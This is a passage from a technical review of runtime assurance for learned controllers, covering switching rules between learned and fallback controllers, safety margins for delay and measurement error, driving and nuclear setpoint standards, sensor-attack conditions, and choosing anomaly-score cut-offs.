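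Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. A monitor that rejected every sequence would also meet the condition on the monitor, so they add a second theorem. It states that the learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor always recognises it as safe.

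Miller and colleagues are more cautious, listing the method as safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state. Mehmood and colleagues' theorem does not need this condition, because it requires the stored sequence to be safe forever. But the guarantee would be lost if the monitor checked only a limited period and did not also show that the system could stay safe from the final state onward.

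In one test, twelve simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7. The second test used F-16 models and a fallback made of collision-avoidance neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet.

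With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The original networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet, so they could stay much closer to their intended routes. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. This leaves almost no room for error, and the F-16 simulations included no uncertainty.

### Switching rules found by reinforcement learning

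Engineers can train the rule instead of deriving it. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Here, the program can only continue with the learned controller or switch.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a rule in a flight simulator. A six-rotor drone had to follow a route inside a box of permitted airspace, in random winds that pushed it out in about a quarter of flights. The fallback turned off the motors and opened a parachute, so the drone could not switch back. Training used a reward of −1 for leaving the box and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside, opening it would be worthwhile roughly when the chance of leaving without it exceeded α. Engineers can therefore set the balance between safety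 and completed missions by choosing α.

The researchers avoided deep neural networks because the switching rule has to be easy to verify. Their rule adds up weighted features: the drone's distance to the edge of the box and its speed in three directions, the wind in two directions, and whether the parachute is open. It switches when the total for switching is higher than the total for continuing. Training failed at first because the program tried random actions at each of hundreds of steps, so it opened the parachute on every flight and never completed a mission. The researchers solved this by starting training from flights recorded under a simpler rule designed by hand.

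This simpler rule, which opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge, was also the baseline. Lazarus and colleagues plotted how often each rule opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside, and the learned rule did better throughout. They report no figures beyond these curves and no safety proof. The baseline was weak because it ignored speed and wind. A boundary derived from the drone's motion would have been a fairer baseline.

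Miller and colleagues connect training to a safety theorem. They give a reward of at most r for each step and a penalty of r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) for an unsafe state, where n is the number of possible states. Discounted rewards can total at most r/(1 − γ). If a policy that depends only on the current state ever becomes unsafe, it does so within n steps, and the discounted penalty then exceeds everything the policy could earn. So if the best policy has a discounted total of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe policy earns more.

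In practice, they replaced n with the length of a training run. For 400 steps and γ = 0.995, this gives a penalty of about 1,485 for a reward of 1 per step. But the theorem applies to the best possible policy, and there is no proof that training found it, so the evidence that the trained rules are safe comes from experiments. The rules are also neural networks with between 500,000 and 2.1 million parameters, the kind of component that Lazarus and colleagues had ruled out for this role.

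The experiments simulated vehicles or aircraft that follow a leader without hitting it. The table gives the average share of time each rule left the learned controller in charge, over 100 random runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Trained rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Turning vehicle with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
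| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule allowed a violation in these runs, but 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In a separate set of runs from three starting conditions, the reachability rule failed once in cruise control, a rule based on simulation failed twice, and the trained rule did not fail.

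The reachability rule is a flawed point of comparison. It used the recoverable set only in cruise control. In the other scenarios, the researchers could not easily compute that set, so they used the safe set instead, although their own counterexample shows that doing so is unsafe. The failure in cruise control is harder to explain, because the theorem rules it out for any run that starts inside a correct recoverable set. The starting state may have been outside the set, or the set or the model may have been wrong.

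The share of time spent using the learned controller is also a poor measure of how well the system does its job. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the cruise-control follower for staying near its target position, use of the learned controller fell from 65.3% to 5.6%, but the follower stayed slightly closer to the leader than before.

### A wrapper that switches on a critic's estimate

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the learned controller will collect from a given state. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses this estimate as a switching score. The wrapper stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step it applies the following rule.

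1. If the system is in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the estimate exceeds the reference value by at least a threshold ν, the learned controller acts and the estimate becomes the new reference value.
3. If it does not, the learned controller still acts with a probability that engineers choose. It can start as high as 1 but has to shrink over time. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

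The wrapper guarantees that the system eventually reaches its goal, provided that the fallback would do so on its own and the critic's estimates have an upper limit. Each use of the learned controller under step 2 raises the reference value by at least ν, so the limit allows only finitely many such uses. The random uses also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. The fallback then stays in control and brings the system to the goal.

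This guarantee does not prevent accidents, since the wrapper, as Malaniya and colleagues state, neither detects nor prevents constraint violations. Their theorem also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state, so it excludes the unrecoverable states that make switching difficult. The wrapper could hand control of the braking vehicle to the learned controller at 12 m because the critic's estimate had risen, and the vehicle would crash.

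The choice of ν affects performance but not the guarantee, which holds for any positive value. Malaniya and colleagues recommend setting it to the difference between the highest and lowest reward within the goal region. They tested values from one sixteenth to 1,024 times the recommended one in four simulated tasks, without random uses of the learned controller. The system reached the goal in every trial.

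The random uses matter more. The two most cautious settings reached the goal in every trial, even with poorly trained networks. In the most cautious one, well-trained networks acted in 10% to 30% of steps. On a pendulum task, this setting achieved an average return of −215, compared with −373 for the fallback alone and −341 for the network alone. A more permissive setting brought a treasure-collecting robot to its goal in only 6% of trials. The theorem still covers this setting, but it guarantees only eventual success, and the trials ended after 1,000 steps. Even a cautious setting can perform worse than the fallback alone if the network is poorly trained. With such a network, an underwater vehicle reached its goal every time but had a return of −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

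### Conservatism, computing time and trust

The table compares the rules using the results that their designers report.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What engineers must trust | Time per decision | Use of the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-based Simplex (Damare and colleagues) | Safety | Model, fallback, certificate | Within a 3.2 ms period | 100% in ordinary runs |
| Reachability with stored proofs (Maderbacher and colleagues) | Safety | Model, fallback, reachability program | 10 ms, or up to 1 s with a new proof | Fallback used 123 to 268 times in 15,000 cycles |
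| Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood and colleagues) | Safety | Model, checking program, first stored sequence | 1.5 to 2 ms to check seven robots | Ten rejected sequences with twelve robots |
| Trained network (Miller and colleagues) | Nothing proved for the trained rule | The trained rule itself | 3 to 6 ms | 47% to 89% |
| Trained linear rule (Lazarus and colleagues) | Nothing proved | The trained rule itself | Not reported | Curves only |
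| Critic-based wrapper (Malaniya and colleagues) | Reaching the goal eventually | Fallback, upper limit on the critic | One run of the critic and a few comparisons | 10% to 30% in the most cautious setting |

The usage figures can't be compared across rows because they depend on how close the task brings the system to danger. The microgrid network stayed away from its voltage limit, while Miller and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the follower had to stay close to the leader at relatively high speed.

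The rules differ more in computing time as systems grow. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the reachability rule took 5 to 11 ms per decision for cruise control and 876 ms for four followers, whereas the trained rule never took more than about 6 ms. Black-Box Simplex takes a lot of computing time when the simulation is detailed. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 s ahead in each 2 s decision period. Running out of time makes the system follow its stored sequence more often but does not make the method unsafe.

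For the braking vehicle, the three rules with a safety proof all give 14.0 m. The formula is the best choice because it is the easiest to compute and check. All three rules rely on the model of the vehicle, so they would switch too late if the model assumed a dry road and the road was wet.

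## Add margins for delay, measurement error and model error

The 14.0 m threshold for the braking vehicle leaves out the full 0.5 s delay before braking, the possible 1 m error in the measured distance and the chance that the road is wet. Engineers allow for these by moving the trigger threshold further from the obstacle. Nagarajan and colleagues consider timing and latency essential to what a runtime assurance system can do. Published rules for cars and nuclear power plants show how to calculate the margins.

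### The braking vehicle, line by line

In the worst case, the vehicle crosses the threshold just after the monitor makes a decision. The learned controller's commands still take effect for the next 0.5 s, and the most dangerous command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². With that command, the vehicle covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s before the brakes begin to work.

| Part of the threshold | Calculation | Dry | Wet |
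|---|---|---|---|
| Travel during the delay at 10 m/s | 10 × 0.5 | 5.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 11 m/s | 11²/(2a) | 15.13 m | 20.17 m |
| **Threshold if readings are exact** | | **20.4 m** | **25.4 m** |
| Largest error in the distance | | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| **Trigger threshold** | | **21.4 m** | **26.4 m** |

On a wet road, the delay alone raises the threshold from 16.7 m to 25.4 m. The vehicle travels 5.25 m of the difference before it starts braking. The other 3.5 m, which is easy to forget, is the extra distance needed to brake from 11 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

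The 0.5 s delay includes the wait of up to 0.1 s for the monitor's next decision. If engineers had measured the delay from that decision, they would have to use 0.6 s, and the wet threshold would be 1.9 m longer. Any time the monitor spends waiting for confirmation also counts as delay.

The last metre is needed because the monitor uses only the measured distance. When the sensor reads 26.4 m, the true distance may be 25.4 m, which is just enough. An error in the other direction makes the monitor switch early, which reduces performance but not safety.

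Model error comes mainly from the braking rate. The designer has to use the lowest rate the fallback might achieve, so unless the monitor has reliable evidence of a dry road, the threshold is the wet-road value of 26.4 m. The acceleration limit and the speed reading can also be wrong. The table shows how a small error in each assumption changes the wet-road threshold.

| Change in one assumption | Threshold rises by |
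|---|---|
| Delay 0.1 s longer | 1.9 m |
| Braking 0.1 m/s² weaker | 0.7 m |
| True speed 0.1 m/s above the reading | 0.4 m |
| Acceleration 0.1 m/s² stronger | 0.2 m |
| Distance error 0.1 m larger | 0.1 m |

So for this vehicle, shortening the delay or measuring the brakes properly is more useful than buying a better distance sensor. Some model errors have no parameter that engineers could adjust. Jäger and colleagues, for example, had to allow for wheel slip by trial.

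The threshold also has to change with speed. At 15 m/s on a wet road, the same sum gives 51.4 m. A monitor that kept the fixed distance of 26.4 m could let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The monitor should therefore calculate the threshold from the current speed v in every cycle. For a wet road this is

d = 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/6 + 1.

Including delay and error lowers the wet-road speed limit for a sensor with a 15 m range from about 9.5 m/s to about 6.8 m/s.

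Even when these margins work as intended, they can make the monitor switch earlier than necessary. Suppose the road is dry, the reading is exact and the learned controller holds its speed at 10 m/s. The vehicle then needs only 17.5 m to stop, so a monitor that switches at 26.4 m stops it 8.9 m short of the obstacle. Better evidence about the road would recover some of this distance, but it would not reduce the allowance for acceleration.

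### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The sum for the vehicle is a special case of a formula from the car industry. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances and required responses. A car driving behind another in the same direction must keep at least

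d = vρ + ½uρ² + (v + uρ)²/(2a) − w²/(2b),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes the response time ρ to react, may accelerate by up to u during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least a. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b. For a stationary obstacle w is zero, and with ρ = 0.5 s the formula gives the 20.4 m and 25.4 m in the table. It has no term for measurement error, so engineers have to add the last metre separately.

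The proof compares the two cars' stopping distances. If the front car brakes harder than the rear car, the gap keeps shrinking from the moment their speeds are equal until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that it is positive at the end. If the rear car brakes harder, the gap can be smallest while both cars are moving, and the formula can give too short a distance. This problem does not arise with a stationary obstacle.

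Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the distance is shorter than d. The rear car may use up its response time but must then brake at a rate of at least a until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula therefore serves as a switching boundary, with braking as the fallback. The proof continues by induction, showing that each dangerous period begins at a distance just long enough and ends without a collision.

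The front car's braking rate b is the hardest value to choose, because the rear car cannot measure it. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road and engineers assume it brakes at no more than 5 m/s². The formula then subtracts 10 m for the front car's braking distance and requires a gap of 15.4 m. If the front car actually brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at 4.7 m/s. An unlimited b would remove this risk, but every car would then have to treat the one in front as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human drivers and automated cars and for wet, icy or snowy roads.

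For cars approaching each other, the model adds their stopping distances, including the distance each travels during its response time. Two vehicles with the example's wet-road values, each moving at 10 m/s, would need 50.8 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) analyses the same-direction and opposite-direction cases separately and gives formal safety theorems for both. It assumes that a car stops fully before changing between forward and reverse.

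### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have already fixed such values for one type of automated driving. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car on suitable roads at up to 130 km/h. One rule concerns a slower vehicle that cuts into the lane ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

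v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The time to collision is the distance divided by v, so multiplying by v gives a distance of v²/(2 × 6) + 0.35v. This is the familiar sum with a braking rate of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.35 s and no acceleration during the delay. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s or 11.8 m.

The rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. The time to collision is counted from when the vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The paragraph does not explain the choice of 6 m/s² or 0.35 s, but because it states both, anyone can check what the rule requires of a particular car.

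The braking vehicle in the example would fail the regulation, which requires it to avoid a collision at any distance over 11.8 m. Even on a dry road and without accelerating, it needs 17.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A larger margin would not help, because the driver who cuts in determines the distance. The manufacturer would need stronger brakes, a shorter delay, or a system that recognises the manoeuvre before the other car enters the lane.

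The United Nations regulation also expresses a threshold as a braking rate. A collision risk counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision, and the system then performs an emergency manoeuvre. Ignoring delay, a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s reaches this threshold 10 m from the obstacle. For ordinary following at up to 60 km/h, the regulation instead prescribes a time gap, which for passenger cars rises from 1.0 s (2.0 m) at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h.

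The rule for ordinary lane changes shows how to set a margin when a measurement is missing. If the system detects no vehicle approaching from behind in the other lane, it has to assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensor. The assumed vehicle travels at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The car may change lanes only if this vehicle would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². A manufacturer that uses a short-range sensor therefore has to accept fewer lane changes.

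### Setpoints in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they choose a trip setpoint, the pressure or temperature at which a reactor shuts down automatically. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses the industry standard ANSI/ISA-67.04.01-2018 as a way to calculate setpoints. The International Society of Automation (ISA) reaffirmed the standard in 2025.

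The method separates the plant's physics from instrument errors. In *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, Arnholt (2011) applied an earlier edition to a planned small reactor and worked through an example with a pressure sensor. The table compares this example with the braking vehicle. Pressures are in psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure).

| Term | Meaning | Pressure | Vehicle, wet road |
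|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical limit | Last value at which protection can start and still succeed | 1,047.0 psig | 25.4 m |
| Total loop uncertainty | Combined error of the instruments | 31.4 psig | 1.0 m |
| Limiting trip setpoint | Analytical limit corrected for this error | 1,015.6 psig | 26.4 m |
| Nominal trip setpoint | Actual setting, with any additional margin | 960.6 psig | 26.4 m or more |

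The analytical limit already accounts for delays. Engineers calculate it from a model of the accident that includes, for example, how long the instruments take to respond and the control rods take to drop. For the vehicle, the equivalents are the 0.5 s delay and the braking distance. Adding the delay again as an instrument error would count it twice.

#### When to add errors and when to combine them

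The pressure reading in Arnholt's example has seven sources of error. The largest is the effect of the sensor's surroundings, at 27.5 psig. Drift, the slow change of an instrument between calibrations, contributes 13.75 psig and the tolerance of the calibration itself 5.5 psig. The other four are 2.75 psig or less. Added together, the seven come to 51.8 psig. The method instead takes the square root of the sum of the squares:

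√(27.5² + 13.75² + 5.5² + 2.75² + 1.1² + 0.69² + 0.55²) = 31.4 psig.

Combining the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares is reasonable because seven independent errors will rarely all be large and point in the same direction. The variances of independent random errors add, so their standard deviations combine in this way. The formula works only if every term covers the same number of standard deviations.

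Engineers have to add errors directly when these conditions do not hold. Arnholt does so for errors that share a cause and for biases, which always point in the same direction. Arnholt adds biases of unknown direction and errors that do not follow a normal distribution in the worse direction. A bias of known size and direction needs no margin if technicians can remove it by calibration.

Suppose the vehicle's 1 m of distance error came from two independent sources of 0.8 m and 0.6 m. The root of the sum of their squares is 1.0 m, so the threshold stays at 26.4 m. If heat caused both errors, they could reach their maximum together and add up to 1.4 m, and the threshold would have to be 26.8 m. Systems that estimate distance with a neural network can have the same problem, since fog or low sun can affect several cameras at once. Engineers should add such errors directly unless they have evidence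 that the errors are independent.

#### How much error to cover

The 2018 standard requires each random error term to cover the true error with 95% probability at a 95% confidence level. The confidence level is necessary because engineers estimate the error from a limited sample, and a small sample requires a wider interval. If they have too little data for such an estimate, they have to choose a bounding value and document its basis.

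A 95% interval is weaker than the vehicle's 1 m limit, which the error never exceeds. If an engineer uses the 95% value in a proof that covers every state, the proof can't show that a collision is impossible, because its result holds only as often as the error stays within the interval.

The allowance for drift can depend heavily on the choice of formula. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of an instrument that is calibrated every 24 months and whose manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of the measuring range per six months. If the drift always continues in the same direction, the total is 1.0%. If the drift in each six-month period is independent, the total is the root of the sum of squares, 0.5%. The Commission's staff and the industry have discussed which assumption is right. Arnholt assumes independence, which halves the allowance in this example, so records of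 how the instruments drift in practice would be worth having.

A larger estimate of error makes the margin safer, but it can hide a fault if technicians also use it to decide whether an instrument still works. The 2018 standard therefore treats larger values as conservative for the margin and smaller ones as conservative for the test. In Arnholt's example, the tolerance for the test is 15.1 psig, less than half of the 31.4 psig in the margin. Technicians who find the setpoint above 975.7 psig have to investigate whether the instrument can still work as required.

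The final step, from the limiting setpoint to the nominal one, depends on judgement. Arnholt adds a margin of 55 psig, more than all seven instrument errors combined, to allow for rounding and avoid needless trips. But lowering a high-pressure setpoint does not by itself prevent needless trips, because it brings the setpoint closer to normal operating pressure. Arnholt's method separately requires enough distance between the setpoint and the highest normal pressure. If there is no room for both margins, engineers need a more accurate instrument or a plant that runs at lower pressure.

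According to ISA (2000), the most common reason setpoints drifted past their permitted limits was that engineers had left too little room for instrument error and calibration. Some had set the trip exactly at the limit. Others had set it so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift moved it out of range, and the trip could no longer work. The vehicle would have the same problem if its threshold were 26.4 m and its sensor had a range of only 26 m.

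### How often the monitor has to check

The time between decisions is part of the delay, so a safety proof can also show how often a monitor has to read its sensors. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues derived such requirements for drones at NASA. They described the learned controller, the fallback and the monitor in a language that combines program steps with continuous motion, and proved safety with a theorem prover. The proof specifies only limits on the learned controller, such as its maximum speed, and assumes that the monitor checks its condition at least once every τ seconds.

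In one example, a drone meets an intruder flying towards it, and the fallback moves it sideways. The two must stay more than a distance D apart, either along the flight path or across it. With a sideways acceleration A, the drone needs √(2D/A) seconds to move by D. The aircraft can approach each other at twice their greatest speed V, and the monitor may notice the danger up to τ seconds late. The learned controller may therefore stay in control only while the distance ahead exceeds

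D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

Suppose D is 50 m, V is 20 m/s and A is 4 m/s². The sideways movement then takes 5 s. The threshold is 254 m if the monitor checks every 0.1 s and 290 m if it checks once a second. The proof also requires the checking interval τ to be shorter than √(2D/A), which is 5 s here.

The other example is a drone that follows a leader and brakes at a rate A if it gets too close. If D is again the required distance and W is the difference between the highest and lowest permitted speeds, the proof requires τ to be at most W/A, the time needed to brake from one speed to the other. Slagel and colleagues discovered this requirement only while working on the proof. The paper's formula for the switching distance appears to contain an error, because the distance gets shorter as τ increases. With W = 10 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the formula gives D + 12.48 m. But the follower can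 close in by 1 m before the next check and by another 12.5 m while braking, so it needs D + 13.5 m. Engineers who use this result should take the condition from the published proof files and check it against a calculation like this one.

Most monitors will easily meet both limits on τ, but the available distance usually sets a stricter one. For example, if the braking vehicle's sensor has a range of 30 m, the wet threshold at 10 m/s must not exceed 30 m. Solving the threshold formula for the delay gives a total of at most 0.69 s. Since 0.4 s of the existing delay has other causes, the monitor could wait up to 0.29 s between decisions, though this allowance disappears quickly at higher speeds.

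### When someone corrupts the measurements

All the margins so far assume that measurement errors are bounded or follow a known distribution. An attacker who can alter a sensor reading can make the error as large as they like. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still work under such attacks, for learned controllers in mobile phone networks that rely partly on measurements from customers' handsets. Authentication does not solve the problem, since it can confirm which device sent a reading but not that the reading is true.

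Al-Eryani proved that a monitor which intervenes only when the system has really crossed the trigger threshold can guarantee safety against q corrupted measurement channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. This means that the system's state can still be worked out from the history of its measurements after any 2q channels are removed. The number is twice q because it is not known which channels are corrupted.

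A vehicle with three sensors that all measure the distance to the obstacle meets the condition for q = 1, because any one of them still gives the distance if the other two are removed. If one sensor is corrupted, a majority vote rejects its reading. With only two sensors, one may read 40 m and the other 20 m, and the monitor cannot determine which is right.

If the condition fails, a safe and an unsafe state can produce identical measurements. No margin, tuning or additional computing power can then separate them. This also applies to monitors that use machine learning, however much training data they have. Engineers have to change the measurements or give up either safety or some use of the learned controller.

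The monitor can keep the system safe by considering every state that fits the measurements and switching if any of them lies beyond the threshold, although this means using the learned controller less. With readings of 40 m and 20 m, the vehicle would brake. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that did this switched at step 13 and kept the network safe, while one that accepted the more favourable state never switched, and the network left the safe set at step 16. An attacker can still force a switch to the fallback by making a dangerous state appear possible. The fallback therefore has to be acceptable as a long-term controller, or the attacker can disrupt the service without causing an accident.

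The theorem assumes noiseless measurements and a monitor that reacts without delay. With noise, 2q-sparse observability is still necessary but no longer sufficient for an absolute guarantee, because the monitor may occasionally rule out the true state by mistake. The proof that this observability is necessary also requires that the learned controller can bring the system into the states the monitor cannot distinguish. The controller could not do so in 5 of 14 configurations that Al-Eryani examined, and this did not weaken the monitor's guarantee in any of the five.

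Engineers can often meet the condition without protecting every sensor. The monitor needs to determine only the quantities in the safety requirement, and a narrower requirement can be easier to satisfy. In a simulated network of six cells, the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate rose from one to two when the requirement covered a single cell, and to three when it covered only the total load. Sensors that an attacker can't reach help even more. If they alone determine the safety-relevant quantities, the monitor can tolerate corruption in all the other channels. Three such counters inside the base stations raised the number of corrupted channels it could tolerate from two to six.

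The position of these counters mattered as well as their number. With two counters in neighbouring cells, the system could tolerate two corrupted channels, but with two placed as far apart as possible it could tolerate only one, so engineers have to calculate the effect of each arrangement. The calculation is sensitive to model error. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from recorded data, an error of less than one per cent changed the tolerable number of corrupted channels by a factor of three. A system can also pass the observability test when a dangerous state barely affects the remaining channels. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating how strongly a state must affect those channels to count as observable.

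## Choose a cut-off for a confidence or anomaly score

The thresholds derived so far all depend on a measured distance. When the braking vehicle's camera network may have missed an obstacle, the monitor has to compare a score with a cut-off instead.

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar. The safety proof assumes the networks that read the sonar images measure distances to within a fixed error. During a dive, the monitor does not have the true distance, so it can only estimate the probability that this assumption holds, for example from signs that murky water has blurred the image.

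Engineers have to decide what the score should predict before they choose a cut-off. A network may interpret an unusual image correctly, and a misinterpreted image may do no harm, so a monitor that hands over control for every unusual image will produce many false alarms, even if it recognises unusual images perfectly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes missed objects that would lead to a collision from missed objects in general, and judges a monitor by how much it improves safety and how much it reduces availability.

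### Why a good average is not enough

If a higher score means more danger, lowering the cut-off catches more unsafe outputs but also rejects more safe ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of unsafe outputs caught against the share of safe outputs rejected for every possible cut-off. Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

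AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it needs no cut-off, but a monitor does need one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that even a perfect AUROC shows only that at least one cut-off separates the test data without error. If the highest safe score is just below the lowest unsafe one, a slightly different cut-off can perform badly.

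They illustrated the problem with a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The monitor had to reject images from other collections, using a score based on the classifier's highest class probability. The table compares a cut-off that rejects 5% of ordinary images with one that rejects 19.6%.

| Images to reject | AUROC | Missed when rejecting 5% of ordinary images | Missed when rejecting 19.6% |
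|---|---|---|---|
| Other objects (TinyImageNet) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

Cut-offs are commonly set to reject 5% of ordinary images, but here that cut-off misses half of the house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend plotting both error rates against the cut-off to show how much a slightly wrong value would worsen them.

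A high AUROC can also hide a slow alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight anomaly detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine, a third of the way through each run. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the next state and uses the prediction error as its score. It was also the slowest, raising the alarm 271.9 steps after the fault on average, when only 334 steps remained. (Runs without an alarm counted as 334.)

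The cause was the cut-off, which the researchers had set at the highest score in fault-free validation data, so few faults quickly produced a score above it. This rule can also make a monitor less sensitive as engineers collect more fault-free data, because the highest score can rise but never fall. A detector that used statistics over short time windows had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49.2 steps to detect faults. Some of this speed may be misleading, since a false alarm just after the fault begins would count as a fast detection.

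AUROC and similar measures, which average over all cut-offs, are still useful for shortlisting scores, but engineers need separate evidence for the cut-off. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the best score on one such measure was also in the top group at a fixed cut-off. The top groups were larger at a fixed cut-off, which made this overlap more likely.

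### The cost rule

Suppose the monitor knows the probability p that the network's current output is unsafe. A false alarm costs c_FA, a missed detection costs c_MD, and correct decisions cost nothing. Handing over then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, and leaving the learned controller in charge has an expected cost of p × c_MD. Handing over is cheaper when

p > c_FA/(c_FA + c_MD).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should hand over when p exceeds 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The rule applies the principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss, which Elkan (2001) set out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

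A needed handover can also have a cost, because the fallback may not prevent the accident. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that accounts for this. In effect, the formula replaces c_MD with the difference between the cost of a miss and the cost of a needed handover. If the fallback prevents only half of the accidents, the threshold in the 99-to-1 example rises from 1% to about 2%. A less effective fallback therefore justifies fewer handovers, since each one achieves less. When the threshold is a measured distance, a less effective fallback instead requires an earlier handover, because weaker brakes have to be applied sooner.

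The rule also treats each decision as final, although the vehicle's monitor makes a new one every 0.1 s. Waiting for another image adds little risk while the obstacle is far away. But if the camera network has missed the obstacle, the monitor has no estimate of its distance, so it has to treat the current decision as the last chance to brake.

#### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 1% of outputs with a score of 1% are unsafe. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose a network reports a 0.5% chance of error for a group of images but is wrong on 4% of them. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, and the expected loss per decision is equivalent to 3.96 false alarms, compared with 0.96 for handing over.

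Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a formula for this loss. When miscalibration changes the decision, the loss is (c_FA + c_MD) times the gap between the true probability and the threshold. Here that is 100 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3, the same loss as three false alarms. When the decision stays the same, the loss is zero, so an error in the score matters only if it moves an output across the threshold. For a fixed ratio of c_MD to c_FA, the score needs to be calibrated only at the cut-off, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also notes.

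Engineers can correct the score by replacing each value with the share of unsafe outputs observed at that value. Or they can keep the score and move the cut-off to where that share reaches 1%. This also works for anomaly scores that were never meant as probabilities, such as a prediction error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both methods give the same decisions if the observed share never falls as the score rises, and that no other rule based on the score alone does better.

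A calibrated score can still hide differences between situations. Suppose the network reports a 0.8% chance of error for a group of images and is right on average. Nine tenths of them show clear weather, where the true chance is 0.1%, and the rest show fog, where it is 7.1%. The monitor should hand over in fog, but no cut-off can separate the fog images from the clear ones because they all have the same score. Engineers would have to calibrate the score separately for fog, retrain the network or give the monitor another input, such as a visibility sensor.

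Calibration also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose engineers calibrate a score on data in which half of the outputs are unsafe, but in operation only one in 1,000 is. If safe and unsafe outputs otherwise look the same in both settings, an output with a score of 91% has only a 1% chance of being unsafe in operation. A monitor that kept its cut-off at 1% would hand over for outputs with as little as a one in 100,000 chance of being unsafe.

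### Tuning with and without knowledge of the threat

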